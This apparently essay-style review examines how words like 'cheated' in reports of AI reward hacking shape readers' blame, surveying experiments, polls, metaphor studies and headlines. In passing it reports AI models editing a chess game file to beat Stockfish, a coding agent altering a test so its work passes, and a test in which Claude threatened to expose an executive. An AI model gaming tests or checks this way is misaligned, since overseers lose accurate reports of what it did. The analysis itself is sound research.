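Readers who respond to grammar in this way are not necessarily irrational. In the first study of *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people who watched an event were more likely to describe it with agentive verbs if they thought the outcome was intentional. Someone who reads "she toppled the candle" therefore has some reason to think the writer holds her responsible. Zhou, Smith and Lee, in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame*, found related patterns in more than 22,000 accounts of personal conflicts posted online. The writers' use of agentive and passive wording differed according to whether other users judged them to be in the wrong. But people who have behaved badly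 may describe events differently, so this does not show that the wording changed anyone's verdict.

A reader who sees "the AI cheated" may likewise assume the journalist has evidence that the system knew the rule. That assumption is wrong if the journalist was only repeating engineers' shorthand.

A sentence such as "a vehicle hit a cyclist" leaves people out, as "the agent cheated" does. Posavec summarises American studies which found that journalists reporting on pedestrians and cyclists killed by cars often leave out the driver or write "vehicle" instead.

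### Viruses and gases as agents

Mrs Smith is a person, so readers already knew she could be to blame. Experiments on health messages come closer to AI because they make a thing the agent. In *Vicious viruses and vigilant vaccines* (2014), 361 students each read one of four versions of an editorial about HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer. Each version described either the virus or people as the agent of infection, and either the vaccine or people as the agent of protection. When the virus or the vaccine was the agent, students rated HPV as a more severe threat and vaccination as more effective, and they supported mandatory vaccination more strongly.

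*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), which applies the same method to AI, reviews similar results. In *Giving Radon Gas Life Through Language*, readers assigned more responsibility to radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses, when it was the grammatical agent. Other researchers found the same effect for obesity, and found that teaching material about viruses was more persuasive when worded this way.

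Making a disease the agent in a sentence can also cause less alarm. UC Davis' *Language shapes perception* describes a 2015 study by Chen, Bell and McGlone in which people felt more at risk of colon cancer after reading phrases such as "I developed cancer" than after "Cancer developed in me". Writers have to choose a subject for each sentence, which may be why *Who's in Charge Here* (2026), a paper on climate messages, calls this feature of language "unavoidable yet understudied".

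The HPV study shows that persuasive wording can leave readers with an inaccurate impression. The vaccine was equally effective whichever version students read, but the two versions gave them different impressions of how well it worked, and these cannot have been equally accurate. A health campaign may accept this inaccuracy. If a leaflet about radon "invading" homes persuades more people to test for it, the false picture does little harm, because the householder still needs to measure the gas and ventilate the house. A false picture of reward hacking could do more harm, because it may lead a developer to choose the wrong remedy.

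### What to expect from "the AI cheated"

These experiments used short texts and mostly measured responses straight away. The online crime surveys took five or six minutes. The results are therefore weak evidence about what readers remember a month later, or how seeing the same word in dozens of headlines affects them. Repetition might strengthen an effect. People who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to seek information about police and prisons, so someone who pictures an AI as a cheat might read further about deceptive machines and never about test design. Nobody followed the readers in the crime experiments for long enough to find out whether the effect grew.

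Most of the questions also asked for opinions, such as how much Mrs Smith should pay, which has no agreed answer. But there is a correct answer to why the coding agent in the earlier example scored well without solving its problems. A reader could blame the agent more after seeing "cheated" and still understand that the grader was faulty, so a shift in blame does not measure how well someone understands reward hacking.

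With those limits, the averages suggest that a single "cheated" in an otherwise informative article would hardly change readers' support for regulation, but might have a small to moderate effect on how much they blame the system. The effect could be larger for reward hacking than for crime. Steen and colleagues suggest that a metaphor may matter only when readers need it to understand the subject, and most people already have a view of crime. Readers may also take "cheated" literally, whereas they know that crime is not really a "beast". They can easily believe that an AI system knowingly broke a rule, and in some cases this may be true.

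A vivid word may also attract more readers, just as human terms held the attention of more pupils in the lessons Lemke studied. This could inform more people and also mislead more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain headline attracts 100 readers, and 60 of them understand that the tests were at fault. A headline with "cheated" attracts 200, and 100 of them understand this. The second headline informs 40 more people but leaves 100 with the wrong idea instead of 40. A newspaper might reasonably accept that trade-off. It makes less sense in a briefing for legislators who would have read the plain version anyway, because the vivid word then gains no readers and still misleads some of them.

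## What experiments on descriptions of AI show

The experiments on crime and candles apply to AI only by analogy. Since 2022, researchers have run several experiments that change how a text describes an AI system and measure what readers think. None concerns reward hacking in the strict sense, but one uses a story about something close to it.

### One article in two vocabularies

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited six published articles into two versions each, with the same content. Three articles were about large language models and three were about recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The anthropomorphic versions described the AI as performing the action and used verbs that usually describe people. The plain versions presented the AI as a tool or used a less human verb. In one passage about what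 nobody fully understands, the anthropomorphic version used the phrase "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the plain version used "the mechanisms behind them".

The 815 participants were American adults without a background in computer science. Each answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages. The questions produced 13 measures, covering who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. As a check that a single sitting could change anyone's mind, 97 of the participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI instead.

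When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI would equal human teachers.

Hou and colleagues supported this conclusion with Bayes factors. An ordinary significance test could not have done so, because a study may fail to find a difference only because it was too small. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results would be under two rival hypotheses. Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 75% of the time, and it lands heads eight times in ten. The probability of this result is 4.4% with a fair coin and 28.2% with the weighted one, so the Bayes factor is 28.2/4.4, or 6.4, in favour of the weighted coin.

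The wording experiment compared the hypothesis that the human and plain versions had the same effect with the hypothesis that their effects differed. Hou and colleagues treated a factor between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive, one above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. The table gives some of their results as factors in favour of no effect, so a figure below 1/3 is evidence that the text changed opinions.

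| Measure | Human against plain wording | Before against after the alarming articles |
|---|---|---|
| AI's responsibility for harm | 7.32 | 2.21 |
| Developer's responsibility for harm | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| Loss of human control | 7.14 | 1.47 |
| Whether AI will equal teachers | 1.78 | 1.80 |
| What safety testing can achieve | 7.96 | 0.027 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.21 | 0.000007 |

How confident someone should be after seeing a Bayes factor depends on what they believed beforehand. For the AI's responsibility, the factor was 7.32 in favor of the wording having no effect. Someone who had thought an effect and no effect equally likely should now be 88% confident that there was none. Someone who had been 80% sure that wording matters should still think there is a 35% chance that it does.

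The result also depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues assumed effects of roughly an eighth of the response scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they repeated the analysis for each technology separately, assuming effects half as large, the number of measures favouring no effect fell from 7 to 2 for language models and from 10 to 3 for recommendation systems. The rest were inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a sizeable effect but weak evidence against a small one. As a rough guide, an experiment with groups of this size (366 and 352 readers) can reliably detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. The average effect in the experiments on political metaphors was about half that.

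After reading the alarming articles, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale and were less confident in safety testing. These were the only clear changes, but the analysis probably missed an effect on concern about losing control of AI. Some questions differed before and after reading, which could have caused a change within one group. Concern fell by between 0.29 and 0.75 points after people read the edited articles, but by only 0.14 after they read the alarming ones, which suggests that the alarming articles kept concern higher than it would otherwise have been.

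Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to what a text says than to its style. That seems right for the texts they used, but these were explainers chosen for their neutral stance, in which nothing went wrong. Like "the model understands language", "the model cheated" describes a machine in human terms, but it also accuses the machine of wrongdoing. The closest thing to a story about cheating was one of the alarming articles, which described a test in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The experiment had no plainly worded version of that article, so it cannot show how much the vocabulary affected readers' responses.

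The plain texts about recommendation systems also sometimes mentioned the companies using them. The anthropomorphic version called the systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while the plain version called them algorithms that "companies use to make predictions". Readers of the two versions did not differ in how much responsibility they assigned to developers. But they were judging harms involving other systems, such as a restaurant's chatbot, so the result is about whether the wording affects judgments of new cases and provides little evidence of how it affects blame for the events in the article itself.

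Hou and colleagues also asked people to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and used a language model to count the human terms in their answers. They report "strong evidence" that the alarming articles increased the use of such terms, but the Bayes factor they give is 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own thresholds. The appendix has no other figure that readers could use to check whether this is a misprint, so the claim that alarming articles lead people to use more human terms remains unproven.

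The experiment measured readers' opinions, not their understanding. Its nine-question reading test was used only to exclude people who got fewer than seven answers right. For the articles on language models, this removed 38 of the 200 people who read the plain version and 25 of the 200 who read the version with human wording. Human wording may have made the articles easier to follow or remember, but a gap this size could well be due to chance, and there was almost no gap for recommendation systems (10 against 9). The questions covered details, such as which kind of neural network language models use, so someone could answer all nine without understanding why a model would exploit a faulty test.

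### Trust in imaginary products

A common worry is that describing AI in human terms makes people trust it too much. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* tested this with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two drone systems or two legal advisers. Each product had two versions of a short sales pitch, one in human terms and one in plain terms. Participants read the human version for one product in each pair and the plain version for the other, then chose which product they would trust more or which they thought would work better for its users.

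The wording made almost no difference overall. People chose the product described in human terms in 51.0% of decisions about which they would personally trust more and 50.9% of decisions about which would work better. Neither figure differs reliably from 50%.

Wording did seem to matter for some products. Inie and colleagues compared the two wordings 32 times, counting each pair, question and round of the study separately. Five comparisons were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Four favoured the human wording, all for recommendation systems or personal assistants, and the fifth favoured plain wording, for drones. People may like a human manner in products that help them choose a film and dislike it in drones that watch them, but five scattered results are weak evidence for any explanation.

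In their comments, many participants said they distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". A reader of a story about reward hacking may likewise care more about what the system was doing, and for whom, than about whether the writer says that it "decided" or "produced an output". But these products were new and had not failed, so any effect of the wording on trust would reveal little about how people explain a failure.

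### Who gets the blame for bad advice

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor looked at an AI that did cause harm. They gave 122 students at the University of South Carolina one of two accounts of "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed its advice ended up in hospital, and one died. In the agentive version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." Students then rated on a 100-point scale how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

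Petersen and Almor report that the agentive version led students with little experience of AI to assign more responsibility to the AI, but did not have this effect on more experienced students (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about 3% of the time). The agentive version also led students at all levels of experience to assign less responsibility to the company. If this reduction is real, a company could escape some blame for a failure just by writing that its product had "made an error".

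The averages don't show either effect. The AI's responsibility averaged 49.9 in the agentive version and 49.1 in the other. The company's averaged 72.1 and 69.3, slightly higher in the agentive version, which supposedly lowered it. Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide here because the ratings fell into clusters. Sixteen students gave the AI no responsibility, while others gave it exactly 50 or 100. This is a fair reason to use a different analysis, but the effects appear only in a statistical model that accounts for experience.

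The published figures for that model are hard to reconcile with the conclusions. The test statistic for the company, −2.01, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044, not the printed 0.036. The coefficients for wording also have the same sign for the AI and the company, although agentive wording is supposed to have raised the AI's responsibility rating and lowered the company's. If Petersen and Almor coded the wording the same way in both analyses, their model implies that agentive wording made the least experienced students hold the company more responsible too.

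The two accounts differed in more than grammar, since only the agentive one called the recommendation an "error" and only the other began with the company as the subject. With 57 readers for one account and 65 for the other, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is roughly the size of the effect in the original candle experiment.

The idea that experience protects readers is still plausible. Petersen and Almor cite a study in which factory workers saw a robot as more human when its description included sentences such as "Paul waits patiently". A later study of technology students did not find this effect, though its methods differed somewhat. If experience does protect readers, engineers may underestimate how the word "cheated" affects other people, because it affects engineers less.

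### When blaming the machine lets the company off

Critics of human wording often assume that blaming an AI more means blaming its makers less. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this by giving an AI a personality. In one experiment, 163 people read about a system that had put high-status people first for COVID-19 vaccines or censored important news. For half of them, the vaccine system was described as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and owned a dog. The others read about an AI program with no such details.

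Participants rated how much each party was at fault on a scale from 1 to 7. Giving the AI a personality raised its rating from 2.36 to 3.03. The company's rating also rose, from 5.63 to 6.04, though that rise could be due to chance.

Another experiment concerned an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old. This time the 101 participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the AI, the team managing it, the programmer, the company and the government. When the AI was described as Tony, "a fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions, its share rose from 5.8% to 10.2%, and the company's fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

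The fixed total explains part of this difference, since any share the AI gained had to come from someone else. It does not explain why the company's share fell by more than the AI's rose, while the programmer's rose slightly. The evidence is also weaker than it looks. Joo's p-values of 0.04 and 0.045 come from one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction, and they would roughly double under the usual two-tailed test. Joo also advises caution because the result depends on how the experiment measured blame.

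Which method is more realistic depends on the situation. A newspaper reader can be angry with both a company and its chatbot, but someone dividing the cost of an accident has a fixed total, so charging one party more means charging another less. A headline is closer to a fixed total because it usually has room for only one subject.

Joo collected the data in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. Describing an AI as a guitar-playing hobbyist is also very different from how reward hacking is usually reported. "Cheated" suggests that a system knew a rule, but not that it has a personal life.

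### An AI that robs a bank to make money

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) contains the story closest to reward hacking. Henry Brown, a user, asks a general-purpose AI to "generate money quickly". The AI considers its options and hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Brown never asked for this, but it fits the literal wording of his instruction. The story has no grader or training, so it illustrates the gap between a stated and an intended goal better than how a reward hack spreads.

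Fifty people rated how far each party had caused the losses, on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 80.4 and Brown 42.2. They also rated the AI as more to blame (78.4 against 45.0) and better able to foresee the outcome. Of the explanations they gave for their answers, 26% mentioned intention or foresight and 20% mentioned the AI's autonomy.

In a second experiment, Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the goal and the method. In one version, Brown told the AI to get the money by breaking into accounts at the bank. In another, he only mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided for itself that money would increase its influence.

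| Who made the choices | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User chose the goal, AI the method | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose the goal and the method | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

The judgements reversed when the user chose the method, although the AI carried out the hack in every version. Whether the AI had also chosen its own goal made almost no difference. These readers put about as much blame on an AI that found a bad way to do what it was asked as on one that sought power.

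The versions described different events, so this result doesn't show an effect of anthropomorphic wording. It is reasonable to blame Brown more when he ordered a robbery. The wording also changed, since only the version in which the AI chose just the method said that it "took the initiative" and "figured out on its own" what to do. A test of wording would keep the events the same and replace those phrases, for example with "the system's search ranked hacking above the other options".

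The experiment does show that the implication that matters most is that the agent chose its method. Both "the agent cheated" and "the agent found a loophole" suggest this. The suggestion is accurate if a model worked out a shortcut that nobody had suggested, and readers then have good reason to assign the system a larger causal role. But if training reinforced a shortcut that the agent had hit on by chance, as may have happened with the circling boat, the same words could lead readers to that judgement without the facts to support it.

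Describing an AI in human terms did not make people treat it as a person. Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a human to make money and the human decided to hack the bank. Participants gave the human a causal rating of over 90, compared with about 80 for an AI that had made the same decision. They rated the human as the greater cause even when the AI ordered the hack and the human only carried it out.

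A further experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had skipped security tests that could have revealed the danger, and Brown had left the system unsupervised. Participants rated the developer and the AI as about equally causal, although the developer was much further removed from the theft. Compared with the earlier experiment, ratings for Brown fell while those for the AI hardly changed, so participants seem to have shifted some of the causal role from Brown, the user, to the developer.

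Dividing the AI into parts had a similar effect. When a language model planned the theft and a separate tool carried it out, Brown's causal rating was 25.0, about half the rating in the story with a single AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across all the actors in a story. The exact size of these differences is uncertain because separate groups of participants read slightly different stories.

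For reports of reward hacking, the main lesson is that it matters whether the story mentions the developer. Participants in the first two experiments had no developer to rate, and neither do readers of news stories that mention only a user and a misbehaving agent. Saying that the company skipped a test would probably do more to make readers hold it responsible than replacing "decided" with a plainer verb. The writer might not even need to remove the anthropomorphic words, since in this experiment the developer's presence barely affected judgements of the AI.

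### Whether dramatic risks crowd out ordinary ones

Human wording could also mislead by distracting readers from everyday harms. If "went rogue" makes them think of machines taking over the world, they may pay less attention to problems such as a coding agent that sells its customers broken programs with perfect test results. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a general form of this argument in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

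The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, in the two experiments that measured this. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants thought more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. There was one hint that the headlines distracted people from present harms. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction.

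People taking a survey can evidently worry about two things at once. But newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, and an experiment on individuals can't show what editors and ministers leave out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), a research review, lists societal and institutional risks separately from effects on what people believe and feel. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also differed in which risks they covered, so their experiment could not show whether anthropomorphic wording itself distracts from present harms.

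### The missing experiment

None of the existing experiments appears to have compared people's responses to the word "cheated" with their responses to a mechanistic description of the same reward hack.

| Study | What differed between the texts | Did an AI cause harm in the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues (edited articles) | Verbs and grammar | No |
| Inie and colleagues | Human or plain product descriptions | No |
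| Petersen and Almor | Grammar, the word "error" and the company's prominence | Yes |
| Joo | A name, hobbies and a personality | Yes |
| Carro and Lagnado | Who chose the goal and the method | Yes |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Which risks or benefits the headlines covered | In some headlines |

The two studies that came closest to changing only the wording described AI systems that were working normally. Most of the studies about harmful AI changed other things too. None of the six studies measured whether readers understood why a system had failed, so they provide evidence about responsibility but almost none about explanation, prediction or the choice of remedy.

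The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Participants could read one of the four wordings compared earlier (cheating, loophole, mechanistic or institutional) about the coding agent that changed a shop's test instead of correcting its delivery charges. Every version would state the same facts about what the agent did, what it was told to do and who had given it access to the test file. Some participants would see only a headline and others a full article, because the wording may matter less when the text explains the mechanism.

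The questions should have answers that are right or wrong on the facts given. Participants could explain in their own words why the agent reported success, then predict what it would do if the company locked the test file or if the task had no tests. They could choose between sterner instructions, hidden tests and a repair to one line of code. They should rate each party's responsibility freely and also divide a fixed total among the parties, because Joo's results suggest the two methods can give different answers. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the wording had any lasting effect.

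The experiment also needs a second story, in which the agent disobeys an explicit instruction not to touch the tests. "Cheated" would be a fair description of that behavior, and a plainer account might mislead readers by suggesting a simple bug. Without this story, the experiment could show only the harm the word does when it is inaccurate, and would miss any benefit of using it accurately.

If a better wording raised the share of readers who explain the failure correctly from 50% to 60%, an experiment would need about 390 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all four wordings of one story would take roughly 1,550 readers, and Hoes and Gilardi recruited three times as many for their last experiment. Detecting an effect as small as the average for political metaphors would take about 1,300 readers per version, which is still feasible with an online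 survey.

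## What surveys and news texts show about public understanding

People who read that an AI "cheated" interpret the word according to how they already think such systems work. Someone who thinks chatbots follow a script may conclude that a programmer wrote the cheating into it, while someone who pictures an eager assistant may conclude that the assistant was dishonest. Recent polls, most of them American, show roughly how common such beliefs are.

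### How people think a chatbot answers

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research polled 2,301 American adults about AI and published the full data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the answers to a multiple-choice question about what an AI is doing when it responds to a prompt:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
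| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a person in the background writes | 6% |

Using chatbots seemed to teach people little about this, since only 27% of regular users chose word prediction. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% of the whole sample said it had read huge amounts of text, and 33% said programmers had written rules for it.

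Mishra treats word prediction as the only correct answer to the first question. It is the best of the four, but many chatbots now search the web before they reply, so some people who chose the database answer may have been thinking of that feature. Even the correct answer leaves out the fact that matters most for reward hacking, which is that developers also train models with scores. People who don't know this cannot explain why special-casing would spread. None of these polls asked about scores or graders.

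The wrong answers would probably lead to different readings of "the agent cheated". Someone who thinks the agent follows a script would blame the company, which is partly right, but would assume that the company had planned the cheating. Someone who thinks the agent uses a database might assume it had looked up answers it was not supposed to see. That happens in some cases of reward hacking, but not when an agent changes a test.

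The same poll included a question about "hallucination", a human word for another kind of AI failure, in which a system makes things up. About half (51%) chose the correct meaning. Another 21% thought it meant that the AI "creates images in its mind", and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Some of them were surely guessing, but a separate survey also suggests that more people know about the failure than know the word for it. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. While 74.4% agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it sounds definitive, only 39.7% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating.

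"Cheating" is an easier word, so readers may be less likely to notice that they have misunderstood it. In stories about AI, it also commonly refers to people using AI to cheat. In January 2025, Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon University, polled 500 people who use language models, and 35% said they had felt that they were cheating. A headline about AI and cheating may first make readers think of a student using AI to write an essay.

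### Feelings, aims and responsibility

To believe that a system cheated, a person has to think that it knew a rule and was pursuing some aim, but not that it feels anything. Pollsters have mostly asked about feelings and consciousness, however, and the results depend heavily on the question.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults in May 2024. They defined subjective experience as perceiving and feeling things, such as sights, pleasure or pain, from one's own point of view. The median estimate of the chance that AI systems already had it was 5%. The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* reports that two-thirds of the people in another survey thought tools like ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. That figure includes people who thought the tools were only slightly conscious, so the two results may conflict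 less than they seem to.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 1,099 American adults, in which 17% believed that sentient robots or AIs already existed, 45% did not, and 38% were unsure. A news story can influence people who are unsure more easily than those who already hold a view.

Behaviour can suggest a mind even without human wording. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit organisation, held discussions with thousands of people in more than 70 countries. According to CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*, 36.3% had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, though this figure combines two different experiences. Participants found adaptive behaviour, such as a change of tone, more convincing than statements of empathy (58.3% against 36.5%). Freire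 and colleagues describe a classic experiment in which people watched moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and fear. A reader might therefore infer a motive from a plain account saying only that a coding agent opened the test file, changed the expected figure and reported success.

Eom and colleagues came closest to asking about aims and blame in their survey. The table combines the three levels of agreement into one figure and the three levels of disagreement into another.

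| Generative AI systems... | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| can only do what humans tell them to do | 41.5% | 25.2% | 33.3% |
| can distinguish what is right and wrong | 20.2% | 24.1% | 55.6% |
| should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions | 65.3% | 23.5% | 11.3% |

The percentages in the last two rows, 65.3% and 55.6%, add up to about 121%, so at least 21% of respondents wanted to hold these systems responsible while denying that they can tell right from wrong. Some may have meant that the companies should answer for their products. The statement about responsibility also mentions the system's "decisions", which implies that the system makes them. Before these questions, respondents had read that generative AI is "a tool" that creates things based on what it has learned, which presents it as both a tool and something that learns.

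It seems many Americans would not find it strange to read a headline that names an AI as the only wrongdoer. They might find it harder to accept that the AI did something its makers had not asked for, because 41.5% think AI can only follow instructions. Those readers could take "cheated" to mean that somebody had told the AI to cheat.

### Twelve thousand metaphors

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked people for their own metaphors for AI instead of giving them multiple-choice questions. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete the sentence "AI is like...". They removed unusable answers, including some that a chatbot had probably written, and sorted most of the remaining 11,790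 metaphors into 20 groups.

People most often compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%). Only 0.5% compared it to a thief, and their answers were mostly about copied work and lost jobs, not about breaking the rules of a task.

Two smaller groups of metaphors come closer to reward hacking. About 4% compared AI to a genie, wizard or fortune teller. People mostly had the genie's magical powers in mind, though in folklore a genie may also grant a wish exactly as worded and ruin the person who made it, which is a fair picture of a badly chosen goal. Another 2% compared AI to an animal. One person described teaching a dog tricks and rewarding it "for doing good things", so they at least knew that reward plays a part in training.

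The human-likeness of the metaphors rose by 34% over the period, as people compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants and less often to computers and search engines. Cheng and colleagues counted a metaphor as human-like if "he" or "she" would fit the AI in the sentence better than "it". The metaphors also became warmer, but they suggested slightly less competence. Headlines about AI cheating fit poorly with this friendlier image. They may surprise readers, or readers may decide that the friendly assistant has a dishonest side.

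People seem to associate AI with killer robots less often than coverage of AI might suggest. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. The phrase "went rogue" could still remind people of such films, even if they first thought of a chatbot.

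One weakness of the metaphor study is that its participants came from Prolific. When Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 Prolific users and to a more representative group, the answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Of the Prolific users, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the other group, and the Prolific users attributed less of a mind to AI. Differences in age, income and similar characteristics did not explain most of this gap, so matching a sample to the census may not remove it. The metaphor study could therefore understate how human AI seems to the general public. The rise over time is less doubtful because the study measured it among Prolific users throughout.

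People's metaphors were also related to their trust in AI. Age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether people distrust AI because they think of it as a thief or call it a thief because they already distrust it.

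### Measuring human wording in papers and headlines

The test with "he", "she" and "it" comes from Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*. Their program takes a sentence about a technical system, hides the words for the system, and asks a language model which pronouns would fit the gap. The score is the natural logarithm of the probability of human pronouns divided by the probability of non-human ones:

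score = ln (P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns))

Suppose the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 30% in "___ fooled its examiners", and "it" 10%. The score is the natural log of the ratio, ln 3, or about 1.1. A score of 0 means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely. The average in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, meaning non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as human ones. So most technical writing is far from describing a system as a person.

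Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts in computer science and statistics, and to the headlines and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited those papers. The news texts scored higher than the abstracts. This was true in each of the ten largest research fields, and also when the comparison included only papers that journalists had cited. The verbs most typical of high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". Low-scoring sentences more often used "develop", "use" and "build", which usually have people as their subject.

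To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand without seeing the scores. The sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores. But individual examples show that the program responds to grammar as much as to claims about minds. It gave a high score to a sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think", where the models are the subject, and a low score to one praising the company DeepMind for making AI models that can mimic human cognition, where the company is the subject. A headline could therefore get a low score while greatly exaggerating what a system can do.

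Ibrahim and Cheng have since extended the count of abstracts to more than 200,000 computer science papers from January 2023 to December 2024. The share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above 0 rose from 34% to 40% overall, and from just over 40% to 48% for papers on large language models. Their update did not cover news headlines, so it does not show whether journalists still use more anthropomorphic wording than researchers.

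These findings do not establish that human-sounding headlines made the public think of AI as more human. The original study found no significant rise over time in the headlines' scores, and its papers ended in September 2023, when the metaphor study had barely begun. People were also talking to chatbots that reply in fluent sentences and call themselves "I", which could have changed their metaphors regardless of press coverage. Journalists may also choose words that their readers already use. Only an experiment can separate these causes, and when Hou and colleagues reworded whole articles, readers' opinions barely changed.

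### How headlines describe reward hacking

AnthroScore's headlines covered every kind of computing research. Four headlines from 2025 and 2026 show how journalists have described reward hacking in particular:

- "When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats, Study Finds" (*Time*, February 2025)
- "AI reasoning models can cheat to win chess games" (*MIT Technology Review*, March 2025)
- "Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated" (Constantin, 2026)
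- "A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems" (Cawley, December 2026)

All four use "cheat" with an AI as its subject, and none mentions a developer or a grader. In at least one case, the word came from the journalist's source. The UK AI Security Institute itself called the behaviour cheating, using a definition that did not depend on the model's state of mind. Constantin's headline repeats the word without the definition, which a headline rarely has room for.

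Leaving out how often the models cheated may mislead readers more than the verb "cheated" does here. "Every model cheated" is true, but it would also be true if each had cheated only once or in every run. Even the worst of the five models cheated in only about one run in seven.

*Time* changed the vocabulary of a study it reported on. In the study, by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, language models played against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. The study's title used the term "specification gaming", but *Time* wrote that the models sometimes cheated when "sensing defeat" and called them "less scrupulous" than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

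The claim about scruples was new. Deep Blue could only choose chess moves, so it could not edit the file that recorded the position, and its good behaviour is not evidence about its character. The claim about sensing defeat had some support, because one model wrote in its notes, after getting into a losing position, that it needed to change its approach. But no model could expect to beat Stockfish by ordinary play, and the study did not include games the models could win for comparison, so it could not show that the prospect of losing caused the hacking.

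The article kept much of the study's substance. It reported that OpenAI's o1-preview had tried to hack in 37% of games and succeeded in 6%, that some other models tried only after hints from the researchers, and that training by trial and error might be part of the reason. People who read to the end could have understood the behaviour fairly well, but those who saw only the headline would have read that AI cheats when it is afraid of losing. Fear of losing is a familiar human motive, but nobody had tested for it in the models. Replacing "cheats" with "edits the game file" would not have removed that motive from the headline, nor would it have fixed the problem Summerfield and colleagues later raised, that the study's definition of a hack included unexpected moves.

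### The drone that was said to have killed its operator

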